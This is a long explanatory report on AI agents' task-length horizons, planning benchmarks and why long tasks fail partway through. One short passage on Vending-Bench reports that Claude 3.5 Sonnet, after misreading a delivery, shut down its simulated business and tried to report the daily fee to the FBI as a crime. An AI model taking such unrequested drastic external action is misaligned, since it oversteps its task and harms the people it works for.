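Naam quantifies this difference in a criticism of METR's graph. In Naam's view, benchmarks favour clearly defined tasks because software has to score them, and forecasters who extend the benchmark trend then predict that AI will soon do years of human work on its own. Naam compares those predictions with OpenAI's internal data and with similar figures from Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon, the document that describes the model and its tests.

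The comparison uses 80% time horizons. Naam gets the benchmark figures by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, into estimated METR horizons. For the most advanced models on 1 September 2026, the estimate is 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, which puts the internal horizons at about 12 minutes and 9 minutes. When Naam matches the models on both sides, the ratios fall to 33 and 41. For *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast AI progress, they are 111 and 114. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than either projection.

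OpenAI's success rates allow a rough check. METR's curve can pass through the two rates for October if each band of task lengths stands for its middle value on a logarithmic scale, 2.8 hours and 5.7 hours. These are one doubling apart, so the slope is the drop in the logarithm of the odds between them:

$$\beta = \ln\left(\frac{0.46/0.54}{0.35/0.65}\right) \approx 0.46$$

The curve then reaches 50% at a little over two hours and 80% at about 15 minutes. The same calculation for March gives a steeper curve.

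| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Finished unaided, 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Finished unaided, 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 h 15 min |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

Naam's figure of 12 minutes therefore looks about right, as does the slow growth, but both depend on choosing an 80% success rate. The implied 50% horizon grew by a factor of about 2.6 in seven months, doubling roughly every five months. The horizon on METR's graph doubles every 3.6 months, so at 50% the horizon for real work is behind the benchmark much more in length than in growth rate. The 80% estimates are also less reliable, because they extend a line through two points to tasks far shorter than any in the two bands.

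Naam responds to several criticisms, including that the Epoch index may not be the ideal measure. The benchmark figure of 26.7 hours looks high. METR's own result for recent models is about forty hours at 50%, and in its 2025 data 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If that still holds, the 80% horizon would be 7 to 10 hours, and OpenAI's internal figure would be 33 to 50 times shorter than that, instead of 133 times. Errors in METR's human task times could explain some of the remaining gap, but ErnestScribbler's analysis suggests that a systematic error of a plausible size would shift the horizons by only a factor of 2.3.

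Another criticism is that some of the tasks people delegate are impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to get an unworkable idea to work, or to fix a fault in a system the agent has no permission to change. Benchmark designers try to remove such tasks, but in a company's records they count as failures. They reduce horizons most at high success rates. If one request in five were impossible, even a perfect agent could not complete more than 80% of requests.

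If one request in four at OpenAI was impossible, the October success rates on the rest would be 61% and 47% (the measured rates divided by 0.75). A curve through these rates has an 80% horizon of about an hour, 3.5 times the uncorrected figure, and a 50% horizon of nearly five hours, about twice the uncorrected figure. Impossible tasks could explain a good part of Naam's ratio, but they would have to be very common to explain all of it. They can't explain Epoch's results, because Epoch's staff regularly do the tasks it tested models on.

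Which tasks are chosen and whose working time sets the standard may matter more. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes skilled people who are new to the project. OpenAI's lengths are estimates for work inside the company, and they are on a different scale if they assume a researcher who already knows the code. By METR's ratio, newcomers take 5 to 18 times as long as insiders, so a task that takes an insider three hours would take a newcomer 15 to 54 hours. A model with a forty-hour horizon on METR's scale should finish about half of such tasks, which is close to the 46% that OpenAI's agents finished.

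That match is weak evidence, since the ratio comes from a handful of changes to one organisation's software. But it suggests that the graph and the company's records may be consistent, and that forecasters go wrong in converting the graph's task lengths into real work. By the same ratio, a model that could finish month-long tasks on METR's scale would be doing work that takes an insider one to four days. Forecasts that treat METR's month as a month of an experienced researcher's work would then be too optimistic by the same factor, which is close to what Naam argues, although the graph itself would be sound.

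Even if Anthropic is far ahead of the two companies whose data Naam uses, that can't explain much of the gap, because METR's forty-hour result also covers OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On Epoch's tasks in October, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the same average score. Anthropic's unreleased models might still do better on delegated work. METR examined internal data from Anthropic in November and found that AI was speeding up the company's progress. But Naam complains that Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence and has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's.

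## Can language models make and revise plans?

A plan for a research project has no answer key, so it can be hard to tell whether a model's plan is bad or just different from a person's. Automated planning, a branch of AI much older than language models, avoids this by studying problems specified so completely that a program can check any plan.

### Planning as a formal problem

Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), in *PlanBench*, set out the standard definition. A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment. An action has preconditions, which are the facts that must be true before it can happen, and effects, which are the facts it makes true (*add*) and the facts it makes false (*del*). If the preconditions of action *a* hold in state *s*, the action produces a new state:

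$$s' = (s \setminus \text{del}(a)) \cup \text{add}(a)$$

A planning problem consists of the available actions, an initial state and a goal, which is a set of facts that must hold at the end. A plan is a sequence of actions. It is valid if every action's preconditions hold just before that action is taken and the goal holds after the last one.

The best-known test problem, Blocksworld, has a hand that can move one block at a time. In one of PlanBench's examples, a red block is on a blue one and a yellow block is on an orange one. The goal is to have the orange block on the red one, which takes four steps:

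| Step | What must be true first | What is true afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unstack yellow from orange | Yellow is on orange with nothing on top of it; the hand is empty | The hand holds yellow; nothing is on orange |
| 2. Put yellow down | The hand holds yellow | Yellow is on the table; the hand is empty |
| 3. Pick up orange | Orange is on the table with nothing on top of it; the hand is empty | The hand holds orange |
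| 4. Stack orange on red | The hand holds orange; nothing is on red | Orange is on red; the hand is empty |

A checking program works through a plan in the same way, updating its list of facts after each action. If the plan left out the second step, the program would reject it at "pick up orange", because the hand would still be holding the yellow block. OpenAI's GPT-4 produced a six-step plan for this problem that also moved the red block onto the table unnecessarily. That plan is valid but not optimal, because a shorter one exists.

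A plan can be slow to find even when it is quick to check. Ten blocks have about 59 million possible arrangements, and a planner may have to search through many of them.

### The case that models only recall plans

PlanBench comes from the group of Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University and a prominent sceptic about planning by language models. The group built it to test whether models make plans or recall similar ones from their training data. It has about 26,000 prompts, set in Blocksworld and in a delivery problem with trucks and planes. Depending on the prompt, the model must make a plan, check one, predict the result of some actions, or make a new plan after an unexpected event.

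The most revealing prompts disguise the names of actions and conditions. In "Mystery Blocksworld", picking up a block becomes "attack", stacking it becomes "overcome", and an empty hand becomes "harmony". The rules stay the same, so the disguised problems are no harder for a conventional planner. In 2023, GPT-4 solved 34.3% of 600 ordinary Blocksworld problems, but only 4.3% of the disguised ones, and 2% when random strings replaced the names.

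GPT-4 did better at replanning, scoring 48.1%. That isn't strong evidence that it could revise plans, because the unexpected event always moved the held block onto another block, and the prompt included a worked example of the repair.

In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) added the theoretical argument that a model can't be searching for a solution in any principled way, because it uses the same amount of computation on each token however hard the problem is. They also argued that models can't overcome this by checking their own work. When GPT-4 reviewed its own attempts to colour a network so that no two neighbours shared a colour, its results got worse because it failed to recognise correct answers it had already found and went on to wrong ones.

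Kambhampati and colleagues suggested two explanations for other researchers' reports that models could plan. First, a model can write a plausible plan from general knowledge, just as anyone who has read about weddings can write a wedding plan, but nobody finds out whether the steps conflict until someone tries to carry it out. Second, people who keep prompting a model until its plan works may be doing the planning themselves without realising it.

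### What reasoning models changed

The argument about fixed computation applies to a model that answers immediately, whereas a reasoning model can write out more working for a harder problem. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) tested o1-preview, an early reasoning model that OpenAI released in September 2024, on the same 600 problems. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary ones, 52.8% of the disguised ones and 37.3% of those with random names. GPT-4 had solved only 10% of the disguised problems, even when the prompt included a translation back into blocks.

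But o1-preview solved only 23.6% of larger problems that needed 20 to 40 steps. The researchers also gave it 100 problems with impossible goals. It recognised that 27 were impossible and wrote full plans for 54, which were necessarily wrong.

Later models did much better on much harder problems. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 new tasks in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. The models had no tools, and a program called VAL checked every plan. The study compared them with conventional planners, including Scorpion Maidu, which had won one of the competition's tracks.

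| System | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model from 2026, lost only 14 tasks out of 245 when names were replaced with random ones. It should have lost far more if it had mostly been recalling plans. Its written reasoning showed that it often recognised the original puzzle anyway, for instance by identifying the warehouse puzzle Sokoban from its structure. But it did this consistently in four domains and never in the other four, and it lost seven tasks in each group, so recognising the puzzle can't explain much of its success.

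The result is limited partly because the test accepted any valid plan, and conventional planners remain far better at finding the shortest one. Gemini 3.1 Pro also did badly in some domains. In Rovers, a resource-management problem, it solved 16 of 45 tasks, while the three conventional planners solved between 28 and 34. Those planners also solve many tasks within seconds on one processor core, whereas the models need clusters of specialised chips.

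Results from autumn 2026 show that the ability is still uneven. On *BANGLAPLAN* (2026), a test of planning under constraints with prompts in Bangla, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol gave exactly the right answer 98.7% of the time. The three configurations that used reasoning all scored above 80%. None of the others scored above 30.9%, and seven scored lower than a program that always answers "infeasible". Puzzles about spatial relations are harder for the best models. On the easy level of *MindTopo* (2026), GPT-6 Astra averaged 82% on planning tasks, while people scored nearly 100%. Over the full set, it averaged about 50%.

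Recent reasoning models can plan well in many settings when someone has written down the facts, the available actions and the goal. The claim that language models cannot plan at all was reasonable in 2023 but is now wrong.

### Adding an external checker

Kambhampati and colleagues see a role for models in planning. In their LLM-Modulo framework, a model generates a plan and separate programs check it. If a checker finds a fault, such as an action whose preconditions don't hold, the model gets that feedback and tries again. With VAL as the checker, GPT-4-era models solved 82% of Blocksworld problems and 70% of delivery problems within 15 rounds. They solved only about 10% in the disguised version of Blocksworld, because a checker can't help much if the model rarely generates anything close to a solution.

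Any plan that passes the checks is correct as long as the checker's description of the world is correct, but the model may never produce a correct plan. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) found that checkers also improved the scores of OpenAI's stronger o1 models. *Planning in the LLM Era* (Katz, Kokel and colleagues, 2026) favors using a model once, to write a planning program for a whole family of problems. People can verify that program and then run it without the model, with little computing power.

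A coding agent that runs tests and fixes what fails works in a very similar way. In the example of an agent with two weeks to improve a model's training recipe, a program could check that the proposed experiments fit the available chips and finish by day fourteen, but not whether they were the right experiments to run. Kambhampati and colleagues also allow for "soft" critics, possibly other language models, that comment on matters such as style, but these critics can't guarantee anything.

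### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave the sceptical case new support in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested reasoning models on four puzzles, chosen because they could be made larger without changing the rules, so that a model's failure on a bigger version could not be due to unfamiliar rules. A simulator checked every move, and the models had no tools.

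One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of disks on one of three pegs. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move *n* disks, the player moves the top *n* − 1 out of the way, moves the largest, and then moves the others back on top of it. The smallest possible number of moves therefore slightly more than doubles with each extra disk:

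$$M(n) = 2M(n-1) + 1 = 2^n - 1$$

Three disks take 7 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

On the smallest puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized ones, but every model's accuracy fell to about zero on large ones, which in the Tower of Hanoi meant around eight disks. Close to that point, the reasoning models began to write shorter reasoning as the puzzles got larger, even though they were well within their output limits. Performance didn't improve when the researchers put the solution method in the prompt, so that the model only had to follow it.

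*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) was the reply that became famous most quickly. Lawsen wrote it largely with Anthropic's Claude Opus and, according to The Decoder, later described it as a joke full of errors. But one of its objections was correct. In Apple's River Crossing puzzle, pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat, under rules about who may be left with whom. If the boat holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, so some of the failures Apple counted were on impossible puzzles. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro only on solvable versions, and Gemini reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four. Apple's researchers dropped the larger cases, but pointed out that the models they tested had mostly failed with three or more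 pairs, and that three pairs need only 11 moves.

Lawsen's objection about output limits is weaker. At about ten tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit leaves room for the full twelve-disk solution, well beyond the eight disks at which models collapsed. Lawsen suggests that models cut long answers short on purpose, and some did write that they were stopping to avoid making the answer too long. But for eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255, and deliberately shortening an answer would explain missing moves better than illegal ones. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, it still began to fail at around eight disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the single-answer test with largely the same models Apple had used and found no answers cut off.

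### Long plans and hard plans

A long solution can be easy to plan. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player can alternate between moving the smallest disk one peg along, always in the same direction, and making the only legal move that doesn't involve it. Following this rule for 1,023 moves takes patience and an accurate record of where the disks are, but no planning ahead. River Crossing with three pairs has a solution about a hundredth as long, but the player has to choose between several crossings and may not discover a bad choice until later. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that four or five pairs with a boat for three took Gemini 2.5 Pro more effort than 100 pairs with a boat for four.

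Apple's result for the Tower of Hanoi is mainly evidence about execution, because the models failed at the same point even when they were given the method. Small errors accumulate over hundreds of moves. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), whose tests included GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, also attributes collapse in this puzzle to models losing track of its state.

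Two further results fit this explanation. Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. They nearly always wrote a correct one, though there were only a few trials. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that completed the 20-disk puzzle, which takes more than a million moves, by splitting it into tiny steps. In Corrêa and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 wrote a valid plan of 1,729 steps for controlling lifts, so there is no fixed limit of a few hundred moves.

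Apple's researchers reply that allowing programs would defeat the purpose, because the standard solution is probably in the training data and reproducing it shows little about reasoning. The Decoder quotes Lawrence Chan, who wrote a critique of the study, asking why anyone should judge the model alone instead of an agent with tools. Both positions are reasonable because they concern different questions. Chan's question is the relevant one for AI research, because an agent that looks after experiments can write a script for any procedure it already knows. It still needs other help with long work that no script covers.

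### Do models look ahead?

All these tests assess what a model writes, but other researchers look for plans inside the network. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers studied whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, when writing a rhyming couplet, chose a rhyme before starting the second line or only on reaching its end. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) describes this experiment and tries to repeat it. Anthropic's researchers identified features (patterns of internal activity that correspond to particular concepts) for the likely rhyme word. When they suppressed these and inserted features for a different word, the ending changed, but only if they did this at the line break before the second line. The model had apparently picked a rhyme before writing the line.

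Evidence from other models is mixed. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports signs of this kind of planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line changed the rhyme in the larger models of Alibaba's Qwen-3 family. But when *Planning or Improvisation?* repeated Anthropic's experiment on open models, the models nearly always wrote the inserted word as the first word of the line, and the rhyme at the end did not change.

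Models' ability to look ahead seems to weaken quickly beyond the length of a line of verse, perhaps ten words. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) found that the signal of planning in two models fell drastically with distance. Rhyme may also be a special case. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) looked for other kinds of text where the method would work, such as computer code and recipes, and found none. It suggests that rhymes are unusually easy to detect because models have distinct features for them, so models may plan elsewhere in ways that researchers can't yet see.

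The couplets are good evidence against the idea that a model chooses each word without regard to what follows, but almost no evidence about how it would plan a two-week project. A model has to write out longer plans in text for itself. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026), the open model QwQ-32B typically needed 15,000 to 20,000 tokens of written reasoning to solve a disguised Blocksworld puzzle of the kind GPT-4 had failed at.

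### When nobody has written down the problem

Formal planning usually assumes that the planner knows all the relevant facts and what each action will do. Neither assumption holds in research. The agent improving a training recipe launches a short run to find out which data mixture is better.

Several benchmarks from 2026 drop some of these assumptions. *DeepPlanning* (2026) tests agents on planning multi-day trips and complicated shopping, where they have to look up facts before they can satisfy the constraints. Even the best agents struggled, though the benchmark dates from January and covers only older models. *AdaPlanBench* (2026) reveals constraints one at a time, some from the user and some from the environment, and the model has to adapt its plan each time. As the constraints accumulated, the plans that failed often served the goal less well or became physically implausible.

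*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 4,209 cases and 12 models to try to separate planning failures from execution failures. It found that the models were weak at making long plans, coping with unnecessary or broken tools, recognising when to refuse an unsolvable task, and improving a plan after the first attempt.

Recognising a hopeless task early also saves compute. *BAGEN* (2026) tests whether models can estimate how much of their budget they still need, or say that the task is impossible. The benchmark measures the tokens saved by stopping failed attempts early and counts the attempts abandoned by mistake. A research agent faces the same choice on day four of a project, when it could waste ten days on a hopeless idea or abandon the only one that would have worked.

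Language models are no longer generally bad at noticing when a plan cannot work. o1-preview missed nearly three quarters of the infeasible problems in Blocksworld, but GPT-6.1 Sol scored 98.7% on *BANGLAPLAN*, which it could not have done if it had missed most of the infeasible problems there. In both tests, however, the prompt included the constraints, so a model could find the contradiction by reasoning carefully.

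Language models have more trouble noticing failure when the prompt doesn't define it. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had two copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro solve the Tower of Hanoi together. In most trials, the pair made no illegal moves but went back and forth indefinitely without getting closer to the goal. GPT-6 Astra made a similar mistake in Epoch's pilot experiment, when it treated missing answers as a finding instead of a sign that the experiment had gone wrong. Developers can't easily correct this through training, because a score at the end of a long task doesn't show which decision caused the failure.

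In 2026, therefore, models seem to have more trouble revising plans, and especially noticing that they need revising, than making them. The evidence isn't conclusive, because most of the benchmarks with changing or incomplete information tested models older than GPT-6, and GPT-6 Astra's results on spatial puzzles show that making a plan can still be the hard part. In the training recipe project, a current agent could probably write a sensible schedule on the first morning. The greater risk is that it would keep following the schedule after a strange result on day six undermined it.

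## Why do long tasks fail partway through?

A two-week research project can take an agent hundreds of steps, such as editing a file, launching a run or copying a result into a table. Even an agent that rarely gets a step wrong will probably get one wrong eventually. The simplest way to estimate the damage is to assume that the agent gets every step right with the same probability *p*, that the steps are independent, and that one mistake ruins the whole task. The chance of getting through *n* steps is then

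$$P(n) = p^n$$

Setting this to one half and taking logarithms gives the length of task that the agent finishes half the time:

$$n_{50} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

| Reliability per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

A model that makes a tenth as many mistakes per step can finish tasks about ten times as long, yet on a test of single steps, an improvement from 99% to 99.9% would look negligible. Sinha and colleagues argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that progress can therefore look slow on short tests while the length of task a model can finish is growing fast.

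The most important thing the formula leaves out is that an agent can notice and repair its mistakes. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) mentions research suggesting that people fail at even trivial tasks between one time in 200 and one time in 100. By the formula, even someone who fails only one time in 200 would probably fail any job of more than about 140 trivial steps. People finish much longer jobs because they catch most of their mistakes. If an agent gets 1% of steps wrong but catches and repairs nine in ten of those mistakes, its effective reliability is 99.9% per step, and it has a 50% chance of finishing 693 steps instead of 69.

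### Does an agent have a half-life?

In 2025 Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, applied the same idea to METR's data in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* Ord counted minutes of human working time instead of steps, and supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute. Success then declines like radioactive decay, with the 50% time horizon as the half-life:

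$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord found that the curve this rule produces fitted METR's results about as well as METR's own logistic curve, which has one more adjustable number. He took the fit to suggest that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

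People's success rate fell more slowly as tasks got longer. About half of METR's human testers succeeded on tasks of an hour and a half, and more than 20% succeeded on tasks of twelve hours. With a constant failure rate, under 1% would have succeeded at twelve hours. This may be because people are better at correcting their own mistakes, but Ord pointed out that combining results from people of different abilities would also produce a pattern like this.

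Ord's formula makes a prediction that anyone can check against METR's published figures. The 80% horizon should always be the same fraction of the 50% horizon:

$$\frac{T_{80}}{T_{50}} = \frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} \approx 0.32$$

| Model | Date of METR's estimate | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (revised) | March 2026 | 55 min | 20 min | 0.36 |
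| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | 0.10 |

The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when Ord wrote, fits the prediction reasonably well, but the later models don't. Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of twelve hours, from which Ord's formula predicts an 80% horizon of almost four hours, more than three times what METR measured.

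Part of the gap comes from the measurement. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports that METR's 95% interval for the model's 50% horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so any single ratio is rough. Models also occasionally fail very easy tasks, which flattens METR's fitted curve and widens the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. When METR refitted the curve as if Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, the 50% horizon dropped to nine hours and the 80% horizon rose to more than two. Errors in the human completion times have a similar effect. A rough correction for them gave a 50% horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 16 minutes, a ratio of about 0.17, which is still half of what Ord's formula predicts.

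Differences between tasks can explain the rest. Suppose an agent's failure rate is constant within every task, but its half-life is one hour on the half of tasks that suit it badly and 60 hours on the half that suit it well. Across all tasks, its 80% horizon is then about 43 minutes, which is 0.17 times its 50% horizon of about 4 hours 20 minutes. The unsuitable tasks lower the 80% horizon by causing failures even at short lengths, while the suitable ones raise the 50% horizon by keeping the average success rate up at long lengths.

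Such differences seem to be large. When METR had GPT-5 repeatedly attempt tasks near its horizon, the model solved most of them either every time or never. If each attempt were like a coin toss, six attempts at a task would all have the same result only about 3% of the time. Many failures therefore seem to depend more on the task than on bad luck, and a longer task is more likely to include something the model can't do at all.

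### Do failures become rarer as a task goes on?

Ord gave up the constant failure rate in February 2026, after Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the rate to change:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^k}$$

Here *s* sets the scale and *k* the shape. The failure rate is constant if *k* is 1 and falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* put *k* at about 0.6 for most AI agents, compared with 0.37 for people. A *k* of 0.6 would make the 80% horizon about 0.15 of the 50% horizon, much closer to the recent figures than 0.32.

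That doesn't follow, because averaging over easy and hard tasks would make a constant failure rate look like a falling one, as Ord noted in a footnote to the 2025 essay. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that whenever the 80% horizon on METR's logistic curve is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, the failure rate within each task could be falling, constant or rising. METR's curve would look the same in all three cases, however much data METR collected.

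Zhao then compared each agent's repeated attempts at the same task, which METR runs several times. If tasks differ a lot, an agent that succeeds at a task once will probably succeed at it again, so the agreement between attempts helps separate differences between tasks from failures that build up within them. Zhao found no evidence of falling failure rates. For several leading models, including o3 and GPT-5, the rates seemed to rise. But on METR's newer set of tasks, this result disappeared when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times.

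Zhao's method also assumes that the first hour of a four-hour task is as hard as a complete one-hour task. Zhao couldn't check this with METR's data, which records only whether the agent finished, and so tested it on an artificial task.

Zhao wrote 100 problems in which each step multiplies the previous result by a number from one list and adds a number from another. Each problem had a 24-step version and a 48-step version that began with the same 24 steps. The open reasoning model Qwen3-8B attempted each version eight times. It got all 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts at the short version, but got those same steps right in only 573 of 800 attempts at the long version.

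By the simple formula, a model that completes 24 steps 87% of the time should complete 48 about 76% of the time. Zhao's results imply that fewer than a quarter of attempts reached the end of 48 steps. The steps were not equally reliable, and the difference between the short and long tasks on the first 24 steps seems to have come mostly from the longer lists of numbers in the long task's prompt. These lists added only 144 tokens, far too few to approach the limit of the context window. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b had the same problem on even longer tasks, but the longer lists explained only about half of the effect.

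The experiments tested two small models, without tools, on one kind of arithmetic, so the size of the effect may be different for agents. But they show that a model can fail at a step it can normally do just because the step is part of a larger task. This problem is separate from the accumulation of small risks, and it makes long tasks harder than you would expect from the formula.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

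Failures on a real project are hard to diagnose because the agent might have had a bad plan, lacked some knowledge, or slipped while carrying out a good plan. Sinha and colleagues designed a task that removed the first two possibilities. They gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers. On every turn they named some of the words, and the model had to look up their numbers and add them to a running total. The dictionary supplied all the knowledge and the named words supplied the plan, so the model only had to carry it out.

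Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones were almost perfect on a single turn. Accuracy per turn also fell as the task went on, contrary to the assumption behind *pⁿ* that it stays constant.

To test whether the length of the conversation alone caused the decline, Sinha and colleagues altered the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, then compared accuracy at the same point in the conversation. The more errors the record contained, the more likely the model was to make a new one, an effect they call self-conditioning. A language model learns by continuing text plausibly, and after many wrong answers, another wrong answer may be a plausible continuation.

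Making the models larger did not fix this, but having them reason before answering each turn did. Their accuracy then stayed roughly the same however many errors the record contained. Reasoning also let them carry out far more steps in a single turn. GPT-5 completed more than 1,000, while models that had to answer immediately completed only a handful.

Today's leading agents all use reasoning models, so self-conditioning in this narrow sense is probably no longer a main reason they fail. Reasoning doesn't remove every problem with long tasks, since both of Zhao's models used it and still had some. It also gives limited protection against a false premise. If the agent improving a training recipe misreads an early result, every later step could be well reasoned and still useless.

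### What an agent forgets

When a long project no longer fits in the context window, the scaffold commonly has the model summarise its work and continue from the summary, often with notes kept in files. Sometimes a new agent takes over from an old one, or one agent passes part of the work to another and gets back a short report. In each case, the model that continues can use information from the earlier work only if an earlier model wrote it down and the current one reads it.

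The agent has to choose what to write down before it knows what it will need. Suppose that on day three the training-recipe agent finds that mixture B beats mixture A by half a percent in one short run, using an old learning rate. Its summary might record only that B is better, because the details seem unimportant at the time. Each new summary is based on the last one, so those details never come back. When B does badly in a longer run on day nine, the agent can't tell how weak the original evidence was.

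Failed attempts are just as easy to lose. METR's typical example of a task lasting several hours is debugging a complex system, because each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. If a summary describes the current code but leaves out the abandoned fixes, the agent may try them again. Notes also go out of date. If the agent changes the learning rate on day six but leaves the old value in its notes, a later agent may rely on that value.

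A larger context window delays these losses, but Zhao's experiments suggest that extra text can itself hurt performance. In another experiment, Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct result of step 24 and asked for steps 25 to 48 as a new problem. The error rate fell back to about the level seen on short problems. Starting again from a short handover can therefore work better than keeping the full record, but the handover has to be correct. Zhao knew the correct result of step 24, whereas a research agent often has only its own account of what it found in the first week.

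### A simulated year of small decisions

Some benchmarks test whether an agent can keep performing well over a long task when no single decision is difficult. Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025) has an agent run a simulated vending machine by ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Some models made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that went badly wrong because it misread a delivery date, forgot an order or got caught up in something irrelevant, and it rarely recovered.

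In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet assumed goods had arrived before they had. It failed to restock the machine, decided to close the business, and then tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime. It could have avoided this by checking whether the delivery had come.

Forgetting was probably not the main cause, because Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these breakdowns and when the context window filled up. An agent can have the relevant facts in its context, or an easy way to look them up, and still act on a mistaken belief.

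Models have improved since then. A second version of the benchmark, from Andon Labs, covers a simulated year. When Google launched Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it reported that the model started the year with $500 and ended with about $5,500 on average. This suggests that a leading model could already keep a simple business going for a simulated year, and Gemini 3 Pro is now several generations old.

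However, a final balance doesn't show how well the agent kept track, because a forgetful agent with a good pricing strategy might earn more than a careful one with a bad strategy. *AutoVend* (2026) criticizes benchmarks that report only the outcome for the same reason. It therefore measures several aspects of running vending machines at individual sites, and how performance changes over time and with the size of the operation.

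### Testing, splitting and voting

The most common remedy is to test the work after each step, before anything else depends on it. Coding agents do this routinely, which is one reason they can finish long programming tasks. By the formula, a test that catches nine in ten mistakes makes the feasible task ten times longer. But the remaining mistakes are the ones the test can't detect. For example, a test for crashes would have missed the output limit that GPT-6 Astra set too low in Epoch AI's pilot experiment.

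Another approach is to divide a task into pieces so small that an agent almost never fails at one, and have several agents vote on each piece. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* did this for the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each agent produced only one move at a time, so a long record could not confuse it. The system collected answers until one led every other by *k* votes, and it discarded answers that showed signs of being unreliable.

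If each answer is right with probability *p*, answers are independent, and all the wrong answers agree with one another (the worst case), the right one wins with probability

$$P_{\text{win}} = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

A single agent that is right 99% of the time has practically no chance of making a million correct moves in a row. If an answer must lead by three votes to be accepted, the chance of an error on any one move falls to about one in a million, so the system would finish the puzzle without an error about a third of the time. With a lead of four, it would do so about 99% of the time. This takes only a little more than four answers per move on average, but more than four million in total.

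The method suits the Tower of Hanoi because a known rule gives the next move, and an agent only needs to know where the disks are to apply it. Research is rarely this easy to divide, because someone has to decide what the pieces are, and an agent working on one piece may need to know why an earlier idea failed.

Voting also depends on agents making different mistakes. If a model usually gets a particular step wrong, more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. Repeated attempts at METR's tasks mostly agreed, so many of the failures there probably can't be fixed by voting.

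### Ten thousand agents and one proof

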